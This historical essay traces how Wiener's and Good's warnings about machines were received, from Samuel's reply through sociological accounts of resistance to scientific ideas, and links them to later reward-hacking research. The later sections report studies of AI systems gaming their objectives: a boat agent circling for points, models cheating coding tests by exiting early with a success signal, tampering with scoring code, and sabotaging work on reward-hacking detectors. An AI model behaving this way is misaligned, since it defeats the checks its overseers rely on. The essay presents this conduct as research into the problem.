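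Barrat was pleased to find that Good had come to share his pessimism, and his account relies on one unpublished document, but he quotes the passage directly and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. He calls the change a U-turn, which is right about Good's advice, but Good had already mentioned extermination almost forty years earlier. Good's opinion of governments seems to have changed most. In 1962 he expected the machines of rival powers to merge peacefully, whereas in 1998 he thought the rivalry would stop anyone from holding back. Nothing in the passage Barrat quotes suggests that Good had found new evidence about how quickly machines would improve one another.

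Hardly anyone could have learned of the change at the time. When Virginia Tech reprinted the chapter in 2005, Good's abstract still began with the original sentence about survival.

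## Did computer scientists resist the warnings?

At least one computer scientist, Samuel, resisted the warnings. He claimed to refute Wiener's in a reply that *Science* published on 16 September 1960, four months after it published the warning. Wiener had built his case on Samuel's checkers program, so the person who knew that evidence best rejected the conclusion. Nobody seems to have answered Good in this way. His chapter met with near-silence, which needs a different explanation.

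Samuel's disagreement does not prove resistance, because he may have had good reasons to reject the warning. That is most likely for the dominance claim, which was premature. Wiener's other three claims were not premature, so if Samuel rejected them, something other than a missing link to accepted knowledge must explain it.

### Barber's account

Barber was a sociologist at Columbia University. Garfield (1992), in *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science*, notes that Robert Merton, who founded the sociology of science, had been Barber's tutor at Harvard. Barber's article on resistance appeared in *Science* in September 1961, a year after Samuel's reply. According to its subtitle, scholars had examined religious and ideological opposition to discoveries much more closely than opposition from scientists. Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*,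 repeats Barber's point that open-mindedness is one of the strongest norms in science. Cases of resistance clash with that norm, so scientists find them embarrassing.

Barber traced resistance to six sources, three of which are ideas that scientists hold: established concepts, preferences about method, and religious beliefs. Thomas Cech's discovery in the 1980s that RNA can act as an enzyme conflicted with established concepts. According to Campanario, all three referees of a paper Cech sent to *Nature* strongly criticised his use of words such as "catalysis" for what RNA does. A preference about method can lead scientists to distrust a result because of how someone reached it, as biologists may have distrusted Mendel's results because he used statistics. And an astronomer who believed that scripture placed the earth at rest had a religious reason to reject Copernicus.

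Barber's other three sources of resistance are social: professional standing, specialization, and the societies and schools that scientists form. Standing can help a claim as well as hurt it. A journal rejected an important paper on symmetry by the physicist Eugene Wigner, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it only because von Neumann was impressed and arranged publication. Specialization hurt Arne Tiselius, whose method of separating proteins later won him a Nobel Prize. A biochemical journal rejected his paper, mainly because it was too "physical". A school can resist an idea by favouring its own members and doctrines when it fills posts and journals.

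Campanario looked for such cases in the memoirs, lectures and other writings of Nobel laureates. He found 19 who had met scepticism from other scientists about the work that later won the prize, and 24 who had trouble with journal editors or referees. His counts show that very good work sometimes meets resistance. They do not show how often, because he did not count the laureates who met none or the bad papers that referees rightly rejected.

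Some of his cases also have little to do with opposition. When Hans Krebs sent *Nature* his discovery of the citric acid cycle in 1937, the editor replied that the journal already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and offered to keep his until there was room. Krebs published it elsewhere within two months. Tiselius's paper drew many requests for copies once another journal had printed it, so a rejection by one editor is poor evidence about a whole field.

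Comparing two similar claims is more informative. The applied mathematician Brian Martin (1978), in *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour*, thought sociologists had given too little attention to commercial and government interests. In 1970 Paul Crutzen suggested that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and his paper attracted little attention. In 1971 Harold Johnston published a paper on the same chemistry and added that the exhaust of supersonic airliners might reduce the ozone layer. The American government was about to decide whether to support such aircraft, and Johnston's paper caused an uproar. Many of his critics also attacked the chemistry, although they had not objected to it the year before.

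Martin concluded that the critics opposed the chemistry because of what it implied for the aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because, as he admits in a footnote, Crutzen had also pointed out the danger from aircraft exhaust, slightly earlier than Johnston, and had little effect. The timing of the American decision may therefore have mattered as much as the content of the papers. Either way, scientists can leave a claim unchallenged while it threatens nobody and attack it once it threatens someone.

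### Samuel's reply

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of Samuel's argument. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had called this belief a popular error, so Samuel was defending it directly against him.

The maxim can mean that a program and its data determine everything the machine does, or that the programmer knows in advance what the machine will do. Suppose someone programs a computer to work out n² + n + 41 for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and to stop at the first result that is not a prime number. The results begin 41, 43, 47, 53. Every result up to n = 39 is prime, and by then the programmer may well believe that the machine will never stop. It stops at n = 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41. The program determined this from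 the start, but the programmer didn't know it.

Similarly, Samuel did not know in advance which terms in his checkers program would end up with the largest weights. The maxim is true of this program if it means that Samuel's instructions and the games determined its play, but not if it means that Samuel foresaw that play. Wiener's claim about unforeseen strategies requires only that Samuel did not foresee it.

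Other researchers made this reply. An article in *Creative Computing* (1977) calls it wrong to conclude that a computer can behave no more intelligently than its programmer, or that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do. Some of this wording had already appeared in a long *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs that proved theorems.

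Samuel also argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. This is true of the checkers program, but it supports Wiener's claim about wrong purposes. If a machine pursues only what someone has specified, it will also act on any mistake in the specification. Subsidiary intentions can make this worse. In Hitch's naval example, the criterion of letting no submarine through leads to keeping every ship in harbour, which no admiral would want.

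Wiener had made the point in 1949, in an essay for the *New York Times* that the newspaper never printed. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines would do what we ask, and not "what we ought to ask them to do". Samuel's remark that a machine is not a genie therefore doesn't answer Wiener's warning. The genie in Wiener's fables is dangerous because it grants the wish exactly as worded, which requires no will of its own.

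Samuel's third argument was that a machine cannot do anything until someone has told it how to proceed. He gave *Fortune* a fuller version in 1964. Burck reports that Samuel expected programs that would change their own rules, and others that would change the way they changed those rules. Samuel also expected that people would eventually write programs that told one machine how to design and build a more powerful one. This is close to the idea Good published in his chapter a year later, but Samuel drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that people would have to show the machine how to do each of these things, which would require them to understand still more, so they would necessarily stay on top.

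The argument shows at most that people must be ahead when the process starts. Samuel had to understand learning well enough to write a learning program, but he did not have to play checkers as well as the program, which consistently beat him by 1964. If people told a machine how to design a better one, they would need to understand their instructions but not the resulting design, let alone the designs of later machines.

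Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, that someone might build a machine as complex as the brain, which could then act independently of people. Because so little was known about how the brain's cells connect, he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Burck added an estimate by others that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion (10¹⁸ dollars), even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. By his own figures, ten billion neurons would cost $500 million, and an average of 100 connections per neuron, or 10¹² in all, would cost $10 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per neuron, the total is only about $1 trillion. It reaches $1 quintillion only if every neuron is connected to every other, which takes 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ connections. The estimate was therefore about a hundred million times too high for a brain with the average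 number of connections that Burck gives. The estimate was not Samuel's, and his main objection did not depend on it, because even with cheap parts, no one would have known how to connect them.

Samuel ended his passage by writing that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. Newell and Simon, two of the leading researchers in the field, were willing to believe something like the second. According to Burck, they argued that man is no more or less determinate than a computer, since his genes program him at birth and his experience does the rest. They therefore rejected Samuel's premise about people, but this disagreement hardly affects most of Wiener's article, because a factory does not need a will to make far more bottles than its owner can sell.

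### Was Samuel right about the machines of 1960?

Samuel was right about dominance, since no program of 1960 had wishes or was beyond its maker's control to correct. His reply would have seemed a sound correction to anyone who read Wiener's article as a prediction that the computers of the day might turn against their owners. Wiener had invited that reading by mixing a claim about an existing program with folk tales and references to Roman slaves.

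Samuel unintentionally gave some support to Wiener's lag claim. He told *Fortune* that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to show that the machine was not really superior. But if retracing a machine's reasoning takes years, nobody can check it before the machine acts, though in checkers the only consequence is a lost game.

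Samuel's reply was therefore only partly resistance. He denied that the program was original in any sense that mattered, although his own paper contained the best evidence that it was. He agreed with Wiener's premise about wrong purposes but did not draw Wiener's conclusion. A historian could attribute this to a misunderstanding over words like "originality" and "intention" as easily as to any deeper reluctance.

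His later comments are harder to defend. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) reviewed a 1952 paper in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers. Samuel called that paper level-headed, but wrote that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

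By 1981 computers had done much good and had not taken over anything. But this is weak evidence against the claim about dominance, which Wiener himself had put a long way off. The claims about lag and wrong purposes depend on what people put machines in charge of, so a good record in some jobs doesn't settle whether machines are safe in others. The word "paranoid" also describes Wiener's state of mind, and is the closest Samuel came in his writing on the subject to dismissing him on personal grounds.

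Samuel's 1981 comments also undermine the paper he was praising. Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he thought computers were far less complex than brains and would always be severely limited. Samuel pointed out that this was wrong, and that Wiener could not have foreseen how fast and complex computers would become, or chips that promised a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. This progress had removed one of Wiener's reasons for not worrying, yet Samuel kept the reassuring conclusion. He also quoted, without objecting, Wiener's statement that the machine's dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to the claim about wrong purposes.

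### Did Barber's sources play a part?

Neither professional standing nor age explains Samuel's reaction. In 1960 Wiener was 65 and one of the best-known scientists in America, while Samuel was a 58-year-old engineer at IBM with a much smaller reputation, so this was not the usual story of eminent scientists dismissing a junior or an outsider. Nor does the case fit the physicist Max Planck's remark, quoted by Campanario, that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Wiener was older than Samuel, and most of the younger people who founded AI did not take up his idea.

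Specialization is a more plausible source of resistance. Wiener was not known for writing programs, and his article gave programmers nothing to try. AI researchers already valued working programs over speculation about what programs might do. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman followed this preference when they left speculative pieces out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), an early collection of AI papers that they edited. Their rule excluded excited forecasts as well as gloomy ones, so it is not evidence of hostility to warnings. But it meant a student could learn about Samuel's program from the collection without encountering Wiener's interpretation of it.

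Many of these researchers thought they were the ones facing resistance. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation wrote the essay "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" to defend research on machine intelligence against people who thought it absurd or distasteful. A bibliography that Ptak (2011) reproduces dates the RAND version to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply, and lists a second version in the magazine *Datamation* in March 1963.

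People struggling to persuade others that a machine could be intelligent at all are unlikely to welcome a discussion of what happens if it becomes too intelligent. This may have made Wiener's warning unwelcome even to researchers who shared his high opinion of what machines could do. But this is conjecture. Armer's concern about the climate for research doesn't show that he or anyone else kept quiet about dangers they believed in.

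The evidence for rivalry between schools is somewhat better. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, later wrote that he had wanted to avoid association with cybernetics so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He was admitting that the new field kept its distance from Wiener partly for personal reasons. But he chose the name in 1955, five years before Wiener's article, so he cannot have been responding to the warning. At most, the separation meant that when the warning came, AI researchers seldom read Wiener and had little reason to think he spoke for their field.

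### IBM's interest

IBM made its money from computers, and fear among customers that the machines might take over would have hurt its business. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline about IBM's experts seeing no threat from "electronic brains". Samuel worked for IBM, and four years later Burck still described him as a consultant to its director of research.

Martin's comparison suggests looking for the influence of such an interest by finding the same claim in a form that threatens nobody and seeing whether it drew the same opposition. Hitch and McKean had warned operations researchers that a plausible criterion can lead to terrible decisions, and no computer company had any reason to reply. When Wiener applied the idea to computers in front of a large audience, Samuel, an IBM researcher, replied within months. This fits Martin's explanation, but a simpler one is that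 Samuel replied because Wiener claimed much more than Hitch and McKean had, and did so while describing Samuel's own work.

Two facts count against a purely commercial explanation. First, IBM hosted the lecture behind Good's 1959 report, which raised the possibility of human extermination. The company was evidently willing to listen to alarming speculation on its own premises, though it might have objected more if customers had been present. Second, Samuel held to his opinion after he left IBM. He had moved to Stanford long before he wrote his 1981 comments, which are harsher about Wiener than the surviving passage of his 1960 reply. He seems to have believed what he said, although his work may have made it easier to believe.

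### A warning with plenty of publicity

Unlike many of Campanario's laureates, Wiener did not have to fight to get into print. He published in *Science* in 1960 and developed his ideas further in lectures at Yale in January 1962 and at a seminar near Paris that summer. The interviewer from U.S. News & World Report began by asking him whether machines would someday get the upper hand, so at least one large magazine thought the question would interest its readers. Freethink shows several newspaper reports about his warnings, one headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

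Wiener's one failure to get an essay into a major newspaper does not look like suppression. In 1949 an editor of the *New York Times* asked him to write about what the ultimate machine age would be like, turned down the first draft, and requested another. The editor then wanted to combine the best of the two drafts, but Wiener declined because that would have taken too much coordination. An editor who wanted to keep the subject out of the paper would hardly have commissioned the essay or asked for more work on it.

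Researchers in the field also had no common position from which to resist him. Burck found that they disagreed "widely and acrimoniously", even about what they had already achieved. Samuel was reassuring because he thought machines could never get ahead of human understanding. But Marvin Minsky of MIT believed that intelligent problem-solving machines would quite possibly dominate the era then beginning, and he predicted that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. In 1957 Simon had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by that forecast with three years left.

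Minsky and Simon thus accepted something like Wiener's premise that machines would become very capable, and Burck presents them as optimistic about it. Their forecasts and Samuel's reassurance could not both be right, so a reader of *Fortune* could have noticed that the experts' calm rested on contradictory assumptions. Good, who expected even more from machines than Minsky did, was one of the few who also saw serious danger.

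The publicity Wiener's warning received is only limited evidence that computer scientists didn't resist it. Magazines print warnings because readers enjoy them, and wide coverage may even have made the subject look less respectable to specialists. Burck opened his article with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, so he placed Wiener's concern among old fears before he said anything about computers. But the publicity rules out neglect as the main explanation for the response to Wiener. Many people who worked with computers must have heard of the warning, and at least one answered it in detail.

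### The silence around Good

Good's chapter left no similar record of criticism. The closest thing to it in print is the cautious note at the end of the chapter by the editor, who had just agreed to publish the argument. Samuel's remarks to *Fortune* about machines that design better machines show that he had considered the idea and was not alarmed by it, but he made them the year before the chapter appeared.

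Good's chapter seems unlikely to have provoked anyone. Good urged computer scientists to build his machine soon, which threatened no company and flattered the profession. If Martin is right that people opposed Johnston because his work threatened an industry, Good's chapter resembles Crutzen's paper, which few people attacked because few had anything to lose from it. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense could leave the chapter unchallenged as speculation with an entertaining title.

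This lack of opposition did not help Good's argument. Looking back on his career in *resistance to scientific discovery*, a letter to Campanario, Lederberg (2004) wrote that it is worse to be ignored than to be disputed. He considered resistance indispensable to science. Wiener's readers could see from Samuel's reply, despite its faults, which assumptions to examine, and others rejected some of those assumptions within a few years. Nobody challenged Good's guess about doubling the cost in this way, although any computer designer could have.

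"Resistance" is therefore a poor description of how computer scientists received Good, unless the word also covers silence. Martin observed that the most common response to an unorthodox idea is probably "not caring — or not knowing". Not caring would fit a claim that researchers understood but could not connect to their work, and not knowing would be neglect. Both would have produced the same silence, so a historian would need to find out from letters, reviews or course lists who read the chapter in the 1960s.

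## What connected Wiener's warning to accepted machine-learning knowledge?

Programmers in 1960 could have connected three of Wiener's four claims to what they already knew, but they would have found nothing to work on as a result. Machine-learning researchers changed that over the next sixty years. They created a standard way to write down a machine's purpose, collected cases in which that purpose went wrong, proved when it must go wrong, and measured how the failure develops. Most of them seem to have done this without drawing on Wiener.

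### The purpose as a written function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning closest to Samuel's checkers program. A program, which researchers call the agent, observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. A reward function then turns the state and the action into a number, the reward. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and training searches for a policy with a high return, the total reward over time:

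return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually just below 1, so later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones.

Samuel had written the aim of winning into his program along with the rules and features of checkers. In reinforcement learning, the training method is general and the designer writes the reward function separately, so Wiener's "purpose put into the machine" came to mean a particular piece of code. The same method can train a program to race a boat or clean a room, depending on the reward function.

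The first two steps towards the wrong-purpose claim connected Wiener's warning to accepted machine-learning knowledge. These steps, that a learning program raises a written score and that only this score affects training, became part of the field's basic definitions. Students could learn them from the standard textbook, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto first published in 1998.

The rest of the argument did not follow automatically. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) point out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that AI researchers typically look for better ways to optimise, on the "often unstated" assumption that better optimisation gives people more of what they want. Much of the research used games, where the score and the aim usually coincide, so researchers had little reason to doubt that assumption.

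### A boat that did not finish the race

Even in a game, an agent can score well without achieving the intended goal. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People playing it try to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove its boat in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. On average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

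A calculation with invented numbers shows why training can favour this. Suppose that finishing earns 100 points after 50 steps, that circling earns 10 points every 5 steps indefinitely, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. Finishing is worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5. Circling is worth 10 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + …) ≈ 194, so an agent that circles has correctly learned the task as the reward function defines it.

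There had been similar cases before the boat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published six months earlier, described a 2002 experiment in which a program evolved circuit designs by repeated selection. One circuit was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Researchers had therefore known of clear examples for more than a decade without treating them as a subject of study.

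The reason may be a belief that Amodei and colleagues set out in order to reject it. Someone might think that cases like these have little in common, that each reflects one designer's incompetence, and that the remedy is to write a better reward function next time. That is a natural view for a programmer who can see the boat circling and start again. Against it, they listed general causes that make a good reward function hard to write:

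- The agent sees the world only through its sensors. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes.
- A measure can follow the aim under ordinary conditions but not under pressure. If cleaning normally uses up bleach, a robot with a reward for using bleach may pour it down the drain.
- A score can feed on itself. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, whether or not they are useful.
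- Something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent that can act widely enough could tamper with it.

Like Chargaff's measurements, the paper and the boat mainly removed a reason for not taking the claim seriously. They did not show how often reward hacking would happen or how much harm it would do. Amodei and colleagues thought that in the fairly simple systems of 2016 these problems might not occur, or that people could correct them without much harm.

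"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also removed a social obstacle. Public discussion of AI accidents had centred on superintelligent machines, which the paper argued led to needless speculation. It distinguished itself from what it called the "futurist community" and proposed experiments on existing systems, such as putting an agent in a room full of vases to see whether it learned to avoid breaking them.

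### When must a stand-in fail?

An example shows that a stand-in for the real aim can do damage, but not when it will. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose reward function includes only some of them. They illustrated this with a system that recommends articles and videos. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community, and the system's true value is the sum of all four. People's attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

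Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement. The starting values below are invented, and no feature can fall below zero:

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
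| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system helps, because the designer gains more from extra revenue and engagement than they lose from what the system gives up. Then the losses outweigh the gains, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start. The measured score rises throughout, so the designer can't detect the change from it.

The loss in the table stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a neglected feature can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount, whatever method the robot uses. The main condition is, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds in many ordinary cases, such as when each extra unit of something is worth less than the last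 and is harder to get.

This supplied a connection because it replaced the claim that a stand-in can damage the aim with conditions under which it must. The same paper considered two remedies. The robot could leave every unmentioned feature as it found it, but it is hard to tell a robot to preserve a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person could keep revising the objective. This reliably helps if the robot does not waste resources, each new objective covers the features that matter most at that point, and the robot does not change the world too quickly for people to react. The last of these conditions, in a theorem about wrong purposes, corresponds to Wiener's claim about lag.

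Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that making a reward function simple and narrow usually does not make it safe. They called two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other can raise the stand-in reward while lowering the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the stand-in for that value counts only the attic, it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) than to cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2), so it is hackable. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it seems safe. Any plan that scores higher on this stand-in cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so its true value is no lower even if it skips the kitchen.

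But this safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, so it scores 1 on both measures. Another always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, so it scores 0.9 on the stand-in but has a true value of 1.9. The stand-in ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, the only unhackable stand-ins are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and useless ones that give every policy the same value.

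The theorem removed an obstacle, the belief that a stand-in is safe if enough care is taken over what it leaves out. It does not show how likely reward hacking is. Skalse and colleagues admitted that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts cases in which a very good outcome gets a low score but training would never find that outcome. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice.

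*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by a threshold. The stand-in must follow the true reward reasonably well under the designer's starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the stand-in gives a policy with a lower true reward than the starting one. By this test, the recommendation system is hacking at the end of the table but not halfway through. This looser definition also lets researchers prove that a method works. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in this sense.

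### Measuring the turn

Samuel had noted that his method needed a task with definite, known rules, which left out most of what people care about. Later researchers removed this limit by training the reward function too. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the score for training the language model, so nobody has to write down what makes a good answer. The score is still a stand-in for people's preferences, because the reward model has learned from a limited number of choices.

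Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises hard for such a score. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges and treated its score as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these to train other reward models, up to about two thousand times smaller. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score.

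In one of their two methods, the language model writes n answers to a question, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n puts more pressure on the score and makes the chosen answers differ more from the model's usual ones. The researchers measured this distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard quantity that for this method equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With one answer d is 0, and with a thousand it is about 2.4.

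They found that the gold score follows a curve of the form d(α − βd). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, and a measured score that rises in step with distance, the two diverge like this:

| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| True reward, d(1 − 0.1d) | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 |

The slope of the true reward is 1 − 0.2d, which reaches zero at d = 5. Optimizing the measured score raises the true reward up to that point and lowers it afterwards. By d = 10 the whole gain is gone, although the measured score has doubled since the peak. These distances are only illustrative. The experiments with this method went up to n = 60,000, or d of about 3.2, and reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers per question. With the real coefficients, the gold score could start to fall much earlier.

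The test was a good one because Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000. For their other method, reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which bends down more slowly. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A larger language model gave better answers to begin with but did not reduce the damage.

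One of their examples shows the effect on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, by the small model's score, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model much lower. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model rated it slightly above the sponge, so the gold model can be wrong too. The experiment compares the small model only with the gold model, and the researchers acknowledged that it leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want.

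Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the true score mainly to training, which moves the answers away from the kind the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the measured score would not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the measured score is the true score plus noise that varies just as much. Answers chosen with a measured score 4 points above average would then be only 2 points better on average, because half of the advantage is luck. The true score would still keep rising, at half the rate of the measured score.

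This experiment supported the wrong-purpose claim somewhat as Hershey and Chase's supported Avery's. It reached the conclusion in a second way, by measurement, and gave other researchers a curve to fit, extend and try to flatten. Unlike Wiener's readers in 1960, a researcher who accepted these results in 2022 had a reason to stop training earlier, collect more comparisons, or use a larger reward model.

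### Findings since 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the decline also appears in some newer methods, which train a language model directly on people's choices and have no separate reward model to over-optimise. The formula that Gao's group had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but another simple curve did about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

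Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is roughly

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of the distance d. Moving further from the starting model helps only until K reaches about log M, and after that the data cannot support any more. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model more than ten times the size of the one in 2022, and the formula fitted closely. They also proved that, within their simplified model, no cleverer use of the same comparisons can do much better.

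To double the gain that the data can support, log M has to grow fourfold, so a designer who starts with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. Wiener advised people to be "quite sure" of a machine's purpose, and this result suggests that becoming surer takes vastly more comparisons if designers only ask people which of two answers they like better.

In all these experiments, the researchers used models they had set up for the purpose. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used real coding tasks from the company's own training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, such as making a program exit with a success signal before any test has run. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where such tricks worked.

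The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the cheating. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of trials. Telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior, though it still used the tricks. The researchers had told the model how to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it, so the result does not show how often this happens by accident. But the finding goes beyond Wiener's article, which describes machines that do harm by pursuing the wrong purpose, but not machines that develop other harmful behavior as a result.

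Other models have cheated without the researchers showing them how. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that some leading models had tampered with the code that scored their work.

### Did these researchers get the idea from Wiener?

Machine-learning researchers mostly credited the idea behind reward hacking to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues all cite Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues do not list Wiener among their references, and neither do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who open with King Midas, the Greek king who starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. The oldest call for safety research that Amodei and colleagues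 mention dates from about twenty years before their own. Hitch had made the same point to operations researchers in 1956, so scholars in different fields seem to have found it several times.

The exception is the group around Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the leading AI textbook. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine. Russell quoted it again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and he has done more than anyone to make it well known.

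Russell also changed Wiener's advice, which was to make sure of the purpose before starting the machine. The 2016 paper proposed a machine that starts out unsure of its purpose. The machine and the person share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, since a correction is evidence about its goal. In the same year, Amodei and colleagues judged that practical systems of this kind were still a long way off.

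Reference lists cannot settle how ideas travelled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not cite Wiener, but they thank Russell for advice, and Hadfield-Menell was the first author of the paper that opens with a quotation from Wiener. Amodei and colleagues also cite that paper, so some of them had probably seen the quotation. A citation, on the other hand, may be only a courtesy. Aouad and colleagues cite Wiener's article when they call over-optimisation a long-standing concern, but their mathematics does not depend on it. On this evidence, the Berkeley group took something from Wiener, while most of the others reached the point independently and have since begun to credit him. A rise in citations to his article would therefore not mean that it had caused the research.

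### The danger of hindsight

A sceptic can object that all this makes Wiener look more far-sighted than he was. He wrote about purposes, wishes and slaves. Readers who already know about reward functions translate his words into their own terms and are then impressed by the fit, but his article contains so many fables that they can easily find some that match.

Wiener told the story of the bottle factory to illustrate delay. The owner learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier, which implies that production was worthwhile until then. Output keeps rising while the benefit first rises and then falls, as in Gao's curve. This resemblance makes it easy to credit Wiener with foreseeing over-optimisation, although he did not say that the factory learns and drew no general lesson about pushing a measure too far.

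The objection fails, however, for Wiener's example of a war machine that wins on points and sacrifices the country. Wiener himself describes the score, the training and the gap between the score and the aim, so his words need no translation. Hitch's example of a navy that satisfies its criterion by staying in harbour confirms that someone writing at the time could mean exactly this.

The objection does limit what Wiener deserves credit for. His article doesn't discuss machines that tamper with their own score, rewards learned from people's choices, or when a stand-in for the real goal is good enough. One general remark comes close to later theory. Wiener expected trouble wherever two very different agencies work together and their communication about their purpose is "incomplete". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) bases its analysis on a similar idea, comparing reward functions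 to contracts that cannot cover every situation. But Wiener wrote only two sentences on the idea, and economists worked out the theory of such contracts without him.

### Which of the four claims do researchers now accept?

Hardly anyone in machine learning would dispute the claim that machines can develop strategies their designers did not foresee. Amodei and colleagues treat "coherent but unanticipated behavior" as a normal result of training, and Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated runner that learned to turn cartwheels so fast that it broke the simulator.

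Researchers in reinforcement learning and AI safety also accept the wrong-purpose claim. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* makes it a definition, calling an AI system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Researchers still disagree about how often a wrong purpose does serious harm. METR and Anthropic have since reported cheating by AI systems, which makes the 2022 judgment that care is usually enough look weaker, though both studied systems under test or in training.

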